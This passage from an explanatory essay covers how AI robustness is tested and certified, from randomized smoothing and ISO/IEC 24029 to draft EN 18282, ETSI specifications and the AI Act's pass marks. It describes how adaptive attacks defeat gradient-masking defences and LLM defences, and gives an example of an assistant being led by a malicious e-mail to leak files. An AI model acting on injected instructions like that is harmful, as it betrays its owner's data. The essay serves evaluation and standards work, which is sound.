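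On ImageNet, their best model had a certified accuracy of 49% for total changes below 0.5. Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by using a second model to remove the noise before classification. That is impressive for a proof, but it covers only very small changes. If an attacker spreads a total change of 0.5 evenly over the 150,528 brightness values in a standard ImageNet picture, each value changes by about 0.0013, or a third of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A black sticker that changes 2,500 pixels by 0.8 in all three colours makes a total change of about 69, almost 140 times the certified limit.

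The method also takes more computing time and reduces accuracy. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each picture. A deployed product can use far fewer, but it still has to run the model repeatedly for every answer, which is difficult for a car that must react quickly. More noise can extend the certificate to larger changes, but it also hides details that the model needs.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a 2021 technical report, divides assessment methods into statistical, formal and empirical ones. The second part, from 2023, standardises how to use formal methods, which rely on mathematical proof. A tester states the property to prove, such as that the network's answer stays the same, and the range of inputs for which it should hold, then chooses and applies a suitable method.

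Two testers who follow ISO/IEC 24029-2 should therefore mean the same thing by a claim of proven stability. But the standard doesn't specify how far a tumour scan may change before doctors should expect a different diagnosis. The location of a change matters as well as its size, because a small change across the whole scan may be harmless but an equally small one in the wrong place may remove the only sign of disease. A medical specialist has to define the range of changes before testers can try to prove stability.

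### Why a fixed test ages

An attacker who learns about a defence can change the attack, whereas the wall in a crash test stays the same when a carmaker strengthens the bumper.

Suppose a developer protects an image classifier by rounding every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and a standard gradient attack can't use it to work out how to change the image. The attack fails, and the defence passes the test. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, use it to alter the image, and try the result on the complete system. The model may be nearly as easy to fool as it was without the defence.

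In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making the gradient less useful, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partially. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 more defences, even though their designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that most of the 12 published language-model defences they tested also failed against adaptive attackers.

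Developers can also train a model specifically for the attacks on a published list. If a standard names ten sticker patterns, a carmaker can include all ten in its training pictures and pass without making the model safer against an eleventh. Keeping the patterns secret helps for a while, but carmakers learn something from each failed test, so the laboratory has to replace the patterns.

A standard can instead require the tester to design an attack for each product. This is closer to what a real attacker would do, but the result then depends on the tester's skill and on how many days the customer pays for. A product scores better when the tester is less skilled or has less time, so the standard also has to say how hard the tester must try. It could require several kinds of attack, evidence that each one works on an undefended model, and a record of how the tester adapted it to the defence.

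### What the draft European standard asks for

Clause 11 of CEN-CENELEC's draft EN 18282 sets testing requirements for high-risk AI systems. Separate subclauses cover poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality, and exploitation of the model or algorithm. Another covers composite and red-team testing, in which testers combine attacks or try to break the system as a real opponent would. Such tests are the most likely to find a route like the one in the Cline case, where a public problem report eventually led to a malicious software release.

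For adversarial inputs, the subclauses cover identifying the relevant attacks, designing and carrying out the tests, and making assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. Under the draft, the provider of a CV-screening program can try hidden sentences, while a lift manufacturer can try false sensor readings. RobustBench instead uses the same set of attacks for every model. The choice of attacks under the draft will matter as much as the score, because a provider who identifies only easy attacks can get an excellent result.

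The draft's definitions could lead a careless tester to leave out some attacks. CEN-CENELEC defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" compared with a typical or expected one. That describes the changes in RobustBench better than it describes a large black sticker or a paragraph hidden in a CV. The draft's definition of model evasion covers any attack that alters correct behaviour on particular inputs, however large the change. A provider should use this broader definition when deciding what to test.

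Clause 11 also includes life-cycle triggers for testing. A provider that retrains a model, for example, can't rely on the old test result.

The draft's acceptance criteria come last and take up less than a page. That leaves little room to set pass marks for every attack on systems as different as recruitment software and lifts, so most providers will probably have to work out their own. Under the draft's fourth principle, its measures aim for proportionate mitigation in line with the state of the art and don't guarantee protection against all possible attacks. The level of protection required may therefore rise as defences improve, even if the standard's wording stays the same.

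### What ETSI's assessors can check

ETSI's specification TS 104 216 gives guidance on evaluating AI systems against EN 304 223, its baseline security standard for AI. The specification was still in development when ETSI published the standard in December 2025. Assessors need the guidance because many provisions of EN 304 223 are too general to apply without interpretation.

Some of ETSI's provisions on testing need little interpretation. Developers must run their own tests before release, operators must test a system before putting it into service, and developers who intend to use a model released by someone else must rerun evaluations on it. An assessor can ask for dated reports of all three. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that developers share their findings with operators, check that outputs don't let people reconstruct the model or its training data, and test a major update as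 if it were a new model.

But EN 304 223 has no pass mark for any of these tests. If a developer tests a malware detector and finds that 85% of attackers' apps can evade it, the developer has still done the test. The result should make it hard to claim that the system can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", which another provision requires. To judge whether a system meets that requirement, an assessor needs to know which attacks count and how often they may succeed. A conformance guide can give a method for deciding both, but one set of numbers wouldn't suit both a malware detector and a program that sorts holiday photographs.

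ETSI also gives more technical advice in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI*, which sorts attacks by whether the tester has full knowledge of the model or none. It lists at least two of AutoAttack's four attacks, Square Attack and FAB, which searches for the smallest successful change. Many of the listed attacks come from research on images, so someone testing a payment agent will be able to use fewer of them.

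The same document covers two techniques for when the tester doesn't know every correct answer. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For instance, a model that detects a tumour in a scan should still detect it after the tester brightens the scan slightly. In differential testing, the tester gives several models the same input and investigates any disagreement. Both can reveal mistakes with little effort, but differential testing won't reveal an attack that causes all the models to make the same mistake.

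ETSI also describes criteria for deciding whether a set of tests is adequate, including coverage. For ordinary software, coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run. For a neural network, it can measure how many internal units, or neurons, the tests have activated. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that increasing neuron coverage could make tests less effective at finding defects. An assessor shouldn't treat high coverage as evidence that a model resists attack.

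Another ETSI report, TR 103 910, adds metrics for robustness and security and recommends methods such as risk-based testing, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*. Testers using this method spend the most effort where failure is most likely or would do the most harm. For a coding agent, they might spend a day testing commands that publish software and an hour testing commands that format text.

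ETSI (2026) published TS 104 008 in January, setting out a method for continuous and largely automated conformity assessment. It argued that one-time audits are no longer sufficient for systems that change through updates and retraining. An automated check can show within hours that a retrained model does worse against a known set of attacks. It can't easily replace a skilled tester who invents new attacks, so a provider may need both frequent automated checks and occasional tests with adaptive attacks.

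### Who sets the pass mark

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance and suited to the system's purpose. Setting thresholds in advance is valuable because a provider who sees the results first can choose a threshold just below them. But the Act does not set the thresholds itself. The AI Office (2025), the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, explains that the provider is also responsible for the EU declaration of conformity.

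An independent body has to check some systems before they are sold. The British Standards Institution (BSI) began piloting assessments of high-risk biometric systems in October 2026, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. High-risk systems include those that identify people remotely or recognise emotions, but not those that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. BSI is not yet a notified body, the EU's term for an organisation that may carry out the official assessment, so its service only helps companies prepare for it.

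BSI also offers a performance assessment for applications built on language models. It can measure whether answers are correct, factually consistent, relevant and free of toxic content, and how good the summaries are. An assistant can score well on all five measures and still send its owner's files to a stranger after reading a malicious e-mail. A buyer who wants evidence about security therefore has to check which test the product passed to get its certificate.

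Whether a test result is acceptable depends on what a successful attack can do. If 2% of attacks on an agent succeed, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The owner of an agent that summarises restaurant reviews may accept that risk, but if one success can transfer money out of a company's account, the owner needs a much lower success rate, a limit on attempts or a person who approves payments.

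A provider can set a pass mark by working backwards from the harm it will tolerate. Suppose a company expects 1,000 attacks a year on its payment agent and will tolerate one fraudulent payment from them every ten years. If there is no other check, no more than one attack in 10,000 may succeed. If staff catch 99% of fraudulent payments before the money leaves, one in 100 may succeed. Specialists can dispute all of these numbers, but they understand payments and staff better than an abstract score.

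Showing that attacks have a very low success rate takes a lot of testing. If a tester tries n independent attacks and none succeeds, the true success rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. To show a rate below one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 attacks with no successes. Even then, the result applies only to attacks like those in the test, and a new method could succeed every time.

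### Whether two laboratories would agree

Part of the disagreement between laboratories comes from chance. Suppose the pass mark is a robust accuracy of 70%, and the true figure for a product is 72%. Each of two laboratories chooses 1,000 pictures at random and runs the same attack. The standard error is

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 points. The product has about a 92% chance of passing at each laboratory, so the chance that one passes it and the other fails it is about 15%. With 10,000 pictures, such a disagreement would almost never happen. If the true figure is exactly 70%, the laboratories will disagree about half the time however many pictures they use.

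A standard can reduce this problem by fixing the sample size and requiring a margin of error. It can also require both laboratories to use the same pictures and software, as RobustBench does. Their results should then be nearly identical, since only the random parts of the attacks differ. This agreement shows that the measurement is repeatable, but it doesn't show that the model is secure, because both laboratories could be running an outdated attack that produces a figure far too high.

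Differences in skill are harder to control. AutoAttack produced lower scores for nearly every model than the original researchers had measured, even though both tests were meant to measure the same property. The differences can be even larger outside digital images. Scano and colleagues repeated the Android malware attack, and Wang and colleagues rebuilt the traffic-sign stickers. Both teams got much worse results than the original researchers.

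None of these studies tested repeatability, because the researchers changed the software, the models or the conditions along the way. A proper trial would send the same AI system and written instructions to several laboratories and compare their verdicts. Testing laboratories in other fields routinely run such trials. None appears to have been published for adaptive attacks on AI, so a committee that writes a pass mark into a standard can't yet say how often two competent laboratories would disagree on whether a system passes.

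Smart cards, such as those in bank cards and passports, offer a practical model. European evaluation laboratories, certification bodies and manufacturers meet to discuss new attacks and agree how to score them. They update their shared guidance without rewriting the Common Criteria. The tests still depend on expert judgement, but the experts work from a common and reasonably current set of attacks. This is easier for smart cards because the products are similar and attackers usually aim to extract or misuse a secret key. A similar group could work for traffic-sign recognition or payment agents, provided manufacturers let the laboratories share what they learn from breaking the products.
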